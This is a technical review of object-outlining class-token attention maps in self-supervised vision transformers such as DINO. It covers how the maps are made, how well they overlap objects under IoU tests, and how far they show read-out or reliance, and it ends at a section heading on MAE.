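# Object-outlining attention maps in self-supervised vision transformers, and what the class token uses

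## How a class-token attention map is made and what it is taken to show

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a set of small squares. It keeps one vector for each square and one more, the class token, whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image. A class-token attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each square at one step of the computation, usually the last. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reported that in networks trained without labels, these maps tend to pick out the objects in a scene. The maps have since become a common way to explain what such a network has found in an image.

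The maps only partly show what the class token's final vector depends on. They often highlight the object, and in small models they show fairly well where the last layer gets its information. In the largest models researchers have examined, they show even this poorly. In a model of any size, finding out which parts of the image the final vector depends on most requires a separate experiment.

### From image to class token

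*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible.

Their network cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, the patch token. The network adds a position embedding to each patch token. This is a learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the image. The network then puts the class token, written [CLS], at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image at the end came from the patch tokens.

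Much of the work on these maps uses a model called ViT-S/16, where S stands for "small" and 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels. The model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, and the class token brings the total to 197 tokens. Each token is a vector of 384 numbers. The tokens pass through 12 layers with the same structure, and each layer has two steps. Self-attention moves information between tokens, then a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately, so information from a patch can reach the class token only through self-attention.

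In self-attention, learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, the layer takes the dot product of the class token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token, its own included. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors *v*:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_{i=0}^{N} a_i v_i$$

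Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and token 0 is the class token. Vaswani and colleagues gave the formula for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each token passes on its value vector, scaled by the attention weight *a*. To "attend" to a token means only to give it weight in this sum. Because the weights add up to one, a patch can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, each time with different learned matrices. The parallel runs are the attention heads. ViT-S/16 has six of them, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the six outputs end to end, multiplies them by one more learned matrix *W*, and adds the result to the vector *z* that the class token had when it entered:

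$$z' = z + [o_1; o_2; \dots; o_6]\,W$$

The path that carries *z* forward unchanged is called the skip connection, and the feed-forward step has one too. Each of the twelve layers therefore adds to the class token instead of building it from scratch.

Patch tokens go through the same process. By the start of the last layer, a token that began as a square of sky has been through eleven rounds of attention to the rest of the image. This mixing can start early. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend across most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

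Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without human labels, using a task whose correct answers come from the images themselves. Caron and colleagues introduced one such method, DINO (self-distillation with no labels), in 2021. It trains a student network to match a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

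### From attention weights to a picture

Facebook's *visualize attention* script contains the full procedure for drawing these maps from DINO models. It runs an image through the network and takes the attention weights of the last layer. For ViT-S/16 at 224 pixels, these are six 197 by 197 tables, one per head, in which each row holds the weights that one token gives to every token, including itself. The script keeps only the class token's row from each table. It drops the first entry, which is the weight the class token gives to itself, and arranges the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. It then enlarges each cell to the size of a patch, without smoothing, and saves one picture per head.

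By default the script uses larger images (480 by 480 pixels) and smaller patches (8 by 8 pixels), which gives a 60 by 60 grid. Caron and colleagues used the same sizes to visualise individual heads, which is a large part of why those pictures are so detailed. The script can also turn a map into a mask by ranking the patches by weight and keeping the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the total, such as 60%.

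The picture omits some of what the formulas contain, including the dropped entry for the class token's attention to itself. Suppose one head gives 90% of its weight to the class token and 10% to the patches, and another head does the reverse. If both spread their patch weights in the same proportions, their pictures look identical, because the script scales the colours of each map from its smallest value to its largest. The picture also omits the value vectors, the matrix *W*, the skip connection and the eleven earlier layers. ViT-S/16 computes 72 rows of class-token attention for every image (six heads in each of twelve layers), and the picture uses only the six from the last layer.

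Researchers also differ in how they turn several heads into one map. Caron and colleagues coloured the heads separately, or showed the best head. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, took the maximum over heads at each position. *CODI* (2026), a paper on training vision transformers, ranks patches by their average over heads, and *DINO-MX* (2025), which describes a software framework for training them, compresses twelve maps into fewer with principal component analysis. The choice affects which patches stand out, because a patch that only one head weights heavily is prominent in a maximum but less so in an average.

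### Overlap, read-out and reliance

People use the finished map to support three claims. The first, overlap, is that the map covers the object. The second, read-out, is that the last layer takes the class token's content mainly from the highlighted positions. The third, reliance, is that the class token's final vector would change most if the highlighted regions were absent from the image.

If the attention map for a photograph of a boat on open water is bright over the hull and sail and dark over the water, the map overlaps the boat. Anyone with an outline of the boat can confirm this without knowing anything else about the network.

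Read-out may still fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class token enters the last layer as a vector of length 50 and the attention step adds a vector of length 5. Even if the attention weights are concentrated on the boat, nearly all of the class token's content came through the skip connection from earlier layers, which the map leaves out. Read-out can also fail because of the value vectors. If they are short at the boat's positions and long at a few water patches with low weights, the water can contribute more to the sum than the boat does.

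Even if read-out holds, and the last layer takes almost everything from the boat's positions, reliance can fail. A token's position in the grid is a weak guide to what the token contains after eleven layers of mixing. The tokens at the boat's positions may carry as much information about the water as about the hull. Painting out the water would then change these tokens, and the class token with them, perhaps by more than painting out the boat would.

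Conversely, a map can outline an object poorly and still mark what the final vector depends on. *CODI* reports that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, gave high attention to a cat's eyes and mouth rather than to the whole animal when trained on ImageNet-1K. Such a map overlaps poorly with the cat, but the final vector may well depend on the eyes and mouth.

### How the maps came to be read

Hopes of this sort date back to the original transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Dosovitskiy and colleagues later wrote that their vision transformer attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification".

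In 2021, Caron and colleagues mostly claimed that the attention maps overlap with objects. The caption of their opening figure says the maps show that the model "automatically learns class-specific features leading to unsupervised object segmentations". Their introduction adds that the features contain the scene's layout, especially object boundaries, and that this information is "directly accessible in the self-attention modules of the last block". In their examples, different heads attended to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some half-hidden bushes. They found that a network trained with labels did worse in cluttered scenes, and they warned that the maps are smooth and "not optimized to produce a mask". They described the class token's role as aggregating information from the entire sequence, which makes it easy to infer that the token relies on the object, but they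 made no claim about what it would lose without the object.

The public announcement, Facebook AI's *Advancing the state of the art in computer vision with self-supervised Transformers* (2021), was worded more loosely. It showed maps for videos of a horse, a BMX rider, a puppy and a fishing boat, called the features "easily interpretable", and said that "DINO focuses on the foreground object". "Focuses" can mean that the weights fall on the object or that the result depends on it, and much of the later confusion is between these two meanings. *DINO-MX* also uses the word, calling self-attention a natural way to see which parts of an image the model focuses on.

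Other papers state the stronger reading outright. *Gait Recognition with Self-Supervised Learning of Gait Features Based on Vision Transformers* (2022) applied DINO to silhouette images of people walking. The maps picked out parts of the body and the walker's outline, and the paper concludes that the model detects the outline and "uses that information for the classification". But the classifier received the class tokens from all twelve layers joined together, while the maps came from the last layer alone and so covered only one of those twelve vectors. Hanna and Borth (2025), in *Know Your Attention Maps*, write that attention maps "offer insights into the decision-making processes" of vision transformers, and in support they cite DINO, whose maps segment objects. This is evidence that the maps overlap with objects, but their claim is much closer to saying that the model relies on the regions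 the maps highlight.

In medicine, the difference could matter to a patient. Grassi, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-EYE*, trained DINO on photographs of the optic disc from 850 people with glaucoma and used the resulting features to sort the discs into clinical types. They drew attention maps to find the regions that "most strongly influenced model predictions". In their examples, four of the six heads each matched one clinical type, and two matched none. But the predictions also depended on DINO's projection layers and a separate classifier, such as a random forest, and the attention weights describe neither. The maps show that some heads fall on places a clinician would also look at. *DINO-EYE* reports no test that removed the highlighted regions, so it is unknown whether those regions drove the predictions.

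Some papers question this interpretation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tried attention maps as a less computationally demanding substitute for a method that discards tokens and measures the effect, but advised against the substitution and described the maps as "qualitative visualizations". Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, credit Caron and colleagues with popularising the use of attention scores to trace outputs back to image regions. This use assumes that the class token is in effect a weighted average of patch features, which they call the patch integration assumption. For the last layer of DINOv2, they found that the assumption was roughly correct in the small models but wrong in the largest, which is relevant to read-out.

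Dallain and colleagues come closer to testing reliance. They check the strong reading, that the map highlights what the model "identified as important for the task". They showed a DINO model only the patches around the highest attention value, then added the next such region, and so on for ten steps. They compared its accuracy with that for regions chosen at random. Accuracy rose faster when attention guided the choice. The model reached most of its full accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but needed nearly the whole image to reach all of it. This is evidence that the highlighted patches are more informative than average. It is weaker evidence for reliance, because a region can be enough to name the object while the final vector still depends heavily on the rest of the picture.

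## How closely the maps match objects

Overlap between an attention map and an object is easy to test because it requires only the map and a hand-drawn outline of the object. DINO's maps match objects far better than chance, and better than the last-layer maps of networks trained with labels. The match is still rough, but how rough is hard to say because the scores depend a good deal on which threshold and head researchers use and what they count as the object.

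### The 60% test

Caron and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the attention. They then compared the mask with the object's true outline using intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. IoU is the area the mask and the object share, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and papers often multiply it by 100.

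For example, an image might have ten patches with attention weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, with the object covering the first five. The top two patches hold 0.50 of the weight, which is below the threshold, and adding the third brings the total to 0.65. The mask therefore consists of three patches, all on the object. The mask and the object share three patches and together cover five, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6.

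Quite different maps lead to the same mask. The table compares this map with two others, all with invented weights.

| Map | Weights on the five object patches | Weights on the five background patches | Attention on the object | IoU at 60% | IoU at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 83% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Concentrated | 0.33, 0.26, 0.25, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.002 each | 99% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
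| Diffuse | 0.22, 0.21, 0.19, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.07 each | 65% | 0.6 | 0.375 |

At the 60% threshold, all three maps score 0.6, although the background receives 1% of the attention in one and 35% in another. At 80%, the original map scores a perfect 1.0, while, oddly, the map with nearly all its weight on the object still scores 0.6. Small changes in attention can also change the score substantially. For example, moving 6% of the attention within the object could change the original map's object weights to 0.28, 0.17, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.11. The top three patches would then hold only 0.59, so at the 60% threshold a fourth would enter the mask and the IoU would rise to 0.8.

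The threshold also limits the IoU of maps that place all their weight on the object, which might be expected to score best. In such a map, the highest-weighted 60% of the object's patches hold at least 60% of the weight, so the thresholded map covers no more than about 60% of the object. Unless the object is only a few patches in size, the IoU cannot rise much above 0.6. To score close to 1, a map has to leave around 40% of its attention on the background, spread thinly enough that every background patch has less weight than any object patch.

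A random mask also scores well above zero. If an object fills a quarter of the image, a mask made of a random 60% of the patches would overlap it on 15% of the image, and the two together would cover 70%, for an IoU of about 0.21.

### DINO's scores and the choice of head

Caron and colleagues ran the test on the PASCAL VOC12 validation images, a set of everyday photographs with outlines for 20 object classes. They compared DINO to the same architecture trained on labels and to an untrained network with random weights. The scores are IoU times 100.

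| Training | 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| None | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The untrained network scores about the same as a random mask would on an object that fills a quarter of the image. With the smaller patches, training on labels raises the untrained score by only two points, while training with DINO roughly doubles it.

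Smaller patches make the maps much more detailed, but they did not raise DINO's score when its class-token maps were thresholded and compared with objects. The finer grid did give the patch tokens better information about where objects were. When Caron and colleagues used patch tokens to follow objects from one video frame to the next, the combined score for region and contour rose from 61.8 with ViT-S/16 to 69.9 with ViT-S/8.

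The match is not particular to DINO, since three other self-supervised methods scored slightly higher with ViT-S/16: MoCo-v2 reached 46.3, SwAV 46.8 and BYOL 47.8. The paper's main text gives the threshold as 60%, but the appendix that lists these methods gives it as 80%, while repeating the same ViT-S/16 scores for DINO, the network trained with labels and the untrained one. Two different thresholds are unlikely to produce the same three numbers to the decimal, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake. Later researchers have used 60%.

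It is also unclear which head the scores describe. The pictures above the table show the best head for each model, but the paper does not explain how it used the heads to compute the table's scores. Another group's script for this kind of test, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, shows one possible procedure. For every labelled class in an image, the script scores each head's mask against the true outline and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over the classes in the image, and then over images.

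This procedure tests whether any head covers the object, which is reasonable for a network whose heads attend to different things. But it uses the true outline to pick the head. Someone looking at six maps of a new photograph has no outline and would often pick a worse map. Taking the best of six scores also raises the result for every network, including the untrained one.

Ziegler and Asano (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation*, avoided choosing a head. They averaged DINO's heads into one map, smoothed it and kept 60% of the weight. On the 1,449 validation images of VOC12, this gave an IoU of 48.7, slightly more than Caron and colleagues reported. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Ziegler and Asano's appendix explains that they counted objects without a class label as foreground. Still, the averaged map reached this score without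 using the true outline, so head selection is unlikely to account for most of DINO's lead.

Ziegler and Asano argue that the masks mark the most discriminative regions and miss the object's shape. The DINO maps scored 36.5 out of 100 on a measure of how well the mask's edge follows the object's edge, while a dedicated saliency estimator, also trained without labels, scored 40.8 and reached an IoU of 55.9. Ziegler and Asano then retrained DINO's patch tokens to group similar object parts and built masks from the groups, which raised the IoU to as much as 59.6.

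### Training methods and layers

The comparison between DINO and a labelled network looks different when it includes the earlier layers. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, examined ViT-B/16, a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, after six kinds of training:

- with labels
- with CLIP, which learns to match images to their captions
- with DINO
- with MoCo-v3, which learns to tell whether two altered views come from the same image
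- with MAE and with BEiT, which both learn to reconstruct missing parts of an image.

The 60% threshold was applied in every layer, and the best head was scored against outlines from PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled object parts.

In all six models the score levelled off around layers 3 to 6, where at least one head already separated the object from its surroundings about as well as any head in later layers. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT scored about as well as DINO. CLIP and the network trained with labels scored similarly at first, but their scores dropped sharply around the middle of the network. People usually plot only the last layer, which exaggerates how much DINO differs from these two models. In its earlier layers, the network trained with labels also forms maps that fit the object fairly well.

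To find out what replaced them, Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's class-token map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the later layers of the labelled network and CLIP, the averages showed scattered, isolated bright patches that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent spatial meaning. Because these patches survived the averaging, they cannot depend much on what is in any one photograph. Walmer and colleagues hypothesise that these layers no longer process the layout of the scene and instead contribute to the final decision, but they did not test this.

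Masks made from the average of all the patch tokens' maps matched objects about as well as masks made from the class token's map, and much better in CLIP's last layer. So the class token is not specially needed to outline an object. Patch tokens, including those on the background, also tend on average to attend to the object.

### More recent models

The scores so far come from models from 2021 or shortly after. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) compared four public models of the larger ViT-L size before turning to their own training method. The four were DeiT III, trained with labels; CLIP, trained with captions; and two versions of DINOv2, one with register tokens, which are extra tokens that correspond to no image patch.

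Their protocol differs from the 60% test in nearly every respect. They averaged the heads, kept every patch whose weight exceeded the map's mean, and treated all labelled objects in a photograph as a single foreground. They tested on VOC12 and ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with one labelled object class each. Besides mean IoU, they reported average precision, which measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels and needs no threshold.

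| Model | Mean IoU, ImageNet-Segmentation | Mean IoU, VOC12 | Average precision, VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 38.21 | 37.98 | 77.54 |
| CLIP | 47.06 | 45.37 | 77.66 |
| DINOv2 | 52.35 | 52.75 | 83.88 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.71 | 55.50 | 84.03 |

The 55.50 does not show progress over the 45.9 of 2021, because Nozawa and colleagues do not say whether their mean IoU averages the score for the object with a score for the background. If it does, an empty mask would score 37.5 on a photograph whose object fills a quarter of the frame, the average of 0 for the object and 75 for the background. Comparisons within the table are more reliable, and there the self-supervised models score higher, as they did in the older results.

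The size of their lead depends partly on the threshold. On VOC12, DeiT III trails DINOv2 with registers by 17.5 points in mean IoU but by only 6.5 points in average precision. The two metrics have different scales, so the gaps are only loosely comparable. A plausible reason for the contrast is that DeiT III and CLIP give very large weights to a few patches, which Nozawa and colleagues regard as artefacts. If one patch takes half of the weight, the others average only about half of the map's mean, so an object patch needs roughly twice the weight of a typical remaining patch to enter the mask. The mask may then miss most of the object even when the map ranks the object above the background.

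Registers, which are meant to remove such artefacts, raised DINOv2's mean IoU by one to three points. But on ImageNet-Segmentation they lowered the share of correctly classified pixels from 76.14% to 73.95%, so whether registers help depends on the measure.

Larger models did not have better maps. Among the public DINOv2 models with registers, the base model scored 65.63 on ImageNet-Segmentation, the large model 53.71 and the giant model 55.56. Nozawa and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they trained their own DINOv2 models, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to the patch tokens. On VOC12, the large model scored 81.13 and the base model 66.82. The larger network's patch tokens thus made it easier to tell which object each part of the image belonged to, while the class token's attention traced objects less well.

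The maps are also less concentrated than they look in the usual pictures. Nozawa and colleagues measured the entropy of each head's attention in their own large DINOv2 model, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, and found an average of 0.88. On a grid of 196 patches, that is as spread out as even attention to about 106 of them. The usual pictures stretch the colours of each map, so attention this evenly spread can still look like a bright object on a dark background.

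### Heads that do not follow the object

Averaging over heads hides the fact that some heads do something other than outline objects. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that DINO's class-token maps often highlight areas with no object and sometimes miss objects. They attribute this to the training task, which trains the class token to summarise the whole image, including texture and context, but not to mark where objects are.

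They therefore set the class token aside and compared patches with one another. For each head they took the patches' query vectors, scaled them to length one and computed how similar every patch was to every other. They did the same with the keys and the values:

$$A_r = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde{r}\,\tilde{r}^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

Here *r̃* contains the scaled vectors of all patches, one per row, and the constant *τ* controls how sharp the result is. The average of the three tables describes how a head groups the patches of an image. Rawlekar and colleagues then clustered the heads of all layers by how similarly they group patches, and called the cluster with the most last-layer heads "object-centric".

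Across 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, four of the twelve heads in the last layer seldom fell into this cluster, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 regularly did. This suggests that a plot of the last layer includes heads largely unrelated to objects and omits earlier heads that are related to them. Walmer and colleagues also found that good maps appear well before the end of the network.

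The count of four needs some caution, though. Rawlekar and colleagues picked out the object-centric cluster by assuming that such heads are most common in the last layer, rather than by checking heads against true outlines. They also sorted the heads by how patches resemble one another, not by where the class token attends, so a head outside the cluster could still have a class-token map that covers the object.

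The better evidence for their approach is that it helps find objects. TokenCut locates an object by splitting the patches into two groups according to their last-layer keys. With the selected heads added, the share of images in which the predicted box was close enough to a true one rose by 3.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the benchmark. But TokenCut already ignored the class token's attention, so these gains show the value of adding queries, values and earlier layers to the last layer's keys. They do not measure how much worse a class-token map would have done.

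The stray bright patches are noise if the goal is to draw a box around the dog. But if the class token summarises the whole image, as Rawlekar and colleagues say, it may well take information about the setting from some of those patches. Removing them from the map would then improve its overlap with the object but make it a less accurate record of the attention.

### Objects in the middle of the picture

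People tend to centre the objects they photograph, so a map that always brightened the middle of the image would match many objects without responding to any of them.

Walmer and colleagues found that the attention maps of DINO's and MoCo-v3's heads form central blobs when averaged across their 5,000 photographs. They attribute this to the heads following the object, which is usually in the centre of the photograph. Nozawa and colleagues found that most DINOv2 heads also concentrate around the centre on average. But averaged maps cannot show whether heads follow objects that are usually central or attend to the centre itself, because both would produce the same blob.

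In an invented example, the mask is a fixed square in the middle of every image, 60% as wide and 60% as high as the frame, and the object is half as wide and half as high as the frame. The mask has an IoU of 0.69 when the object is exactly central, and still 0.40 when the object sits a fifth of the frame's width to one side. DINO's 45.9 on VOC12, or 0.459 on the same scale, lies between the two. Real objects are smaller, less regular and often several to a photograph, so a fixed mask would probably do worse on VOC12 than this example suggests, but there is no good reason to expect it to do as badly as an untrained network.

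The obvious check is to run the fixed mask through the same test as a baseline. Caron and colleagues did not report one, and neither did Ziegler and Asano or Nozawa and colleagues. They compared against other networks and other methods of finding objects. An untrained network is a poor substitute for the fixed mask because it has not learned where photographers put things. Another check would be to score each map against the outline from a different photograph. Any part of the score that remained would not depend on what was in the original image.

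Some evidence suggests that position matters. In one of Nozawa and colleagues' examples, a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head of DINOv2 attended at least partly to the box, and the resulting mask was ambiguous. They suspect this happened because part of the box is visible in the middle of the picture. When they added a training loss that ties heads to randomly chosen regions, the masks became less accurate in the centre and more accurate towards the edges, as one would expect if the original model favoured central objects.

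But centring cannot be the whole explanation. The network that Caron and colleagues trained with labels also learned from ImageNet, where it saw photographs composed in the same way, yet its last-layer maps scored barely above those of an untrained network. DINO's heads also pick out different things within a single photograph, which no fixed mask could do. Most likely, DINO's maps respond to objects and also benefit from where objects tend to be. How much of the 45.9 comes from each is unknown.

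### What a match is evidence for

If a map matches the object, the patch tokens on the object have keys that distinguish them from most of the background by that layer. This is a substantial finding for a network trained without labels, and it has practical uses. Ziegler and Asano used DINO's maps as a rough guide to the foreground while retraining the patch tokens. In a segmentation test that sorted the patches into 500 clusters, they scored 50.7 after training on the patches the maps marked as foreground, 47.8 with all patches and 41.4 with mostly background patches.

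It is weaker evidence about the class token in particular. If the patch tokens' attention outlines the object about as well on average, much of the outline presumably comes from the keys, which all tokens share, and less from anything distinctive in the class token's query.

A better match does not go with a more informative class token either. Researchers often judge the token by classifying each image according to the labels of the images whose class tokens are most similar. In Caron and colleagues' tests of models trained for 300 rounds, DINO classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly this way and BYOL 66.6%, although BYOL had the better maps. Accuracy varied far more among the models that Walmer and colleagues studied. The network trained with labels, whose last-layer maps no longer matched the object, classified 83.79% correctly, compared with 76.06% for DINO. MAE, whose maps could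 match objects about as well as DINO's, reached 45.19%, and BEiT reached 26.84% at its best layer. The training tasks of MAE and BEiT set no goal for the class token.

The labelled network's class token clearly carries information about the object, since it identifies the object more reliably than those of the other networks, yet the network's last attention map does not show the object. So a map can miss the object even when the class token has information about it. Nor does a map with an IoU of 1 prove that the class token uses only information from the object. As with the boat on open water, the tokens marked by the map could carry much of what earlier layers gathered from the surroundings.

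## How training shapes the maps, and whether the representation changes with them

DINO's training task compares only what the network computes from the class token for different crops of the same photograph. Nothing in the task refers to objects or attention, so the outlines in the attention maps are a by-product. Training the class token to summarise images tends to make its attention more selective, but the quality of the maps is otherwise only loosely related to the quality of the class token. Some networks have good maps and poor class tokens, and one group improved the maps while classification became slightly worse.

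### What DINO's training compares

Caron and colleagues cut two large crops from each unlabelled training photograph, typically covering more than half of the image each, and several small crops that cover less than half. They scale the large crops to 224 by 224 pixels and the small ones to 96 by 96, and randomly change the colours and blur.

The student network processes all the crops, and the teacher only the two large ones. In both networks, a few extra layers called the projection head turn the final class token into a list of *K* scores. A softmax then turns the scores *g(x)* for a crop *x* into probabilities:

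$$P(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(g(x)^{(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(g(x)^{(k)}/\tau)}$$

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest scores. The *K* outputs have no preset meaning, unlike the classes of a network trained with labels. The patch tokens do not enter the projection head, so they affect the result only through what they pass to the class token.

Training adjusts the student's weights *θₛ* to minimise

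$$L = \sum_{u \in G} \; \sum_{w \in V \setminus \{u\}} H\big(P_t(u),\, P_s(w)\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a^{(i)} \log b^{(i)}$$

Here *V* contains all the crops, *G* contains only the two large ones, and *Pₜ* and *Pₛ* are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The loss compares each large crop *u* with every other crop *w*. The cross-entropy *H* is low when the student gives high probability to the same outputs as the teacher. With eight small crops, for example, the sum has 18 terms, 16 of which compare a small crop with a large one.

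The loss changes only the student directly. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

The value of *λ* rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher had better features than the student throughout. When they copied the student's weights into the teacher, training failed to converge.

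The two networks could also agree by producing the same output for every image. Two adjustments to the teacher's scores prevent this. Centring subtracts a running average of the scores, which stops any single output from dominating but pushes the probabilities towards being equal. Sharpening uses a low temperature, which has the opposite effect. For example, with made-up scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the student's temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04 gives 92%, 8% and 1%.

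### Why matching crops might favour objects

In the photograph of the boat on open water, one small crop might show part of the sail, while the teacher's large crop shows most of the boat. The two crops may have few pixels in common, so the student cannot match the teacher's output by describing the shared pixels. It does better if it produces much the same output for a piece of sail as for a whole boat. A class token that gathers information from the boat's patches would help. Caron and colleagues say the small crops encourage "local-to-global" correspondences, and Nozawa and colleagues add that this suits images with one large, dominant object.

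But other small crops show only water, and the student has to match the same target from those. It can lower its loss on them only by learning what kinds of scene open water tends to appear in. The target may also shift towards describing the setting, because the teacher is an average of past students and the setting is easy to predict from almost any crop. So the same loss also favours a class token that carries context. More of the small crops miss the object when it is smaller in the photograph.

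Both arguments are inferences from the form of the loss. The measurements suggest that small crops matter more for the content of the class token than for the outlines. Caron and colleagues report that object outlines appeared with several self-supervised methods, but high nearest-neighbour accuracy appeared only with certain components, including small crops and the running-average teacher. *ViTAMINS* (2026), a study of contrastive training, also shows last-layer maps that separate foreground from background without DINO's particular training techniques, though only in example pictures.

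MAE and BEiT don't match crops during training, yet Walmer and colleagues found that some of their heads overlapped objects about as well as DINO's. So an outline can appear in at least one head without crop matching, though crop matching may still be why outlines appear in DINO's last layer in particular. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without the small crops that miss the object, then compare both the maps and the class tokens.

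### A simplified theory of where attention goes

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) proved which patches a much simpler network attends to after training. The network has one layer with one head, fixed value vectors and no class token. For contrastive training, its output is an average over all patches. Each simplified image consists of several areas. All patches in an area share one feature, and one area has many more patches than the others.

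Contrastive training pulls together the outputs for two altered versions of an image and pushes them away from the outputs for other images. Huang and colleagues showed that this training makes every patch, whatever its position, attend almost entirely to the largest area.

A case with two areas shows why. Suppose that in both versions of an image, the patches give a share *a* of their attention to the larger area and 1 − *a* to the smaller. If the two areas have unrelated features of equal strength, the similarity of the two outputs is proportional to

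$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

The similarity between outputs is 0.5 when attention is split evenly between the two areas, 0.52 when one area's share, *a*, is 0.6, and 0.82 when *a* is 0.9. Concentrating attention on either area therefore makes the outputs more similar. Attention starts out even across patches, so the area with more patches begins with the larger share. Training increases that share fastest, which widens the gap.

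Masked reconstruction leads to a different result in the same theory. To fill in a missing patch, the network needs the feature of the area the patch belongs to, so it learns to make each missing patch attend to visible patches from the same area.

The theory gives a reason why contrastive training would concentrate attention on the largest area of an image, whether or not that area is the object. Huang and colleagues treat the largest area as the main object, but in the boat photograph it would be the water. In real training, the model must also tell images apart, and this might shift attention to the boat because water appears in many unrelated photographs. The theory cannot capture this effect because it assumes that different kinds of image have no features in common. It also does not cover DINO's loss, which does not push different images apart.

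Huang and colleagues also examined real ViT-B/16 networks. For each patch, they found the ten patches it attended to most, then measured how much the positions of these ten differed from patch to patch. The positions differed less in DINO, MoCo-v3 and a network trained with labels than in MAE. This is consistent with the prediction that patches attend to the same area, but it does not test whether that area is the largest one.

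### One map for many tokens

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, had already found this pattern. They mainly compared MoCo-v3 with SimMIM, which learns by masked reconstruction. In MoCo-v3's later layers, patches in different places had almost identical attention maps, which showed the shape of the object. SimMIM's maps changed with the position of the attending patch.

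To measure this, they treated attention as a joint distribution over the attending patch *q* and the attended patch *k*, and computed the normalised mutual information:

$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

*I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing *q* helps to predict *k*, and *H* is the entropy. If all patches have the same map, the score is 0. In the later layers, MoCo-v3 scored much lower than SimMIM. DINO's scores were also low, while MAE and BEiT behaved more like SimMIM.

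Tokens with the same attention map also receive the same content, because attention averages the same value vectors for each of them. Park and colleagues found that MoCo-v3's last attention step shifts all the patch tokens of an image in nearly the same way. The shift differs between images and moves them further apart, so it helps distinguish images but does little to distinguish patches within an image.

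If this extends to the class token, a patch of open water would have almost the same map as that token, and the map would describe the layer's attention in general, not the class token's in particular. In support of this, Walmer and colleagues found that averaged patch maps match objects about as well as class-token maps.

But Park and colleagues measured maps for attending patches, so applying their finding to the class token is an inference, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the class token with patch tokens in three versions of DINOv2 and in DeiT III. In all four models, the normalisation step that rescales each token just before attention made the class token much less similar to the patch tokens, with the average similarity falling to around zero or below. The class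 token therefore enters the attention step as a rather different vector, and its query could produce a different map. Comparing the class token's row of attention weights with the patches' rows, head by head, would settle the question.

Park and colleagues also describe the maps as nearly the same across heads. This is probably too strong for DINO, since Caron and colleagues showed heads attending to different objects in one photograph. Each head may well have similar maps for every token and still differ from the other heads.

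### Good outlines and a weak class token in MAE

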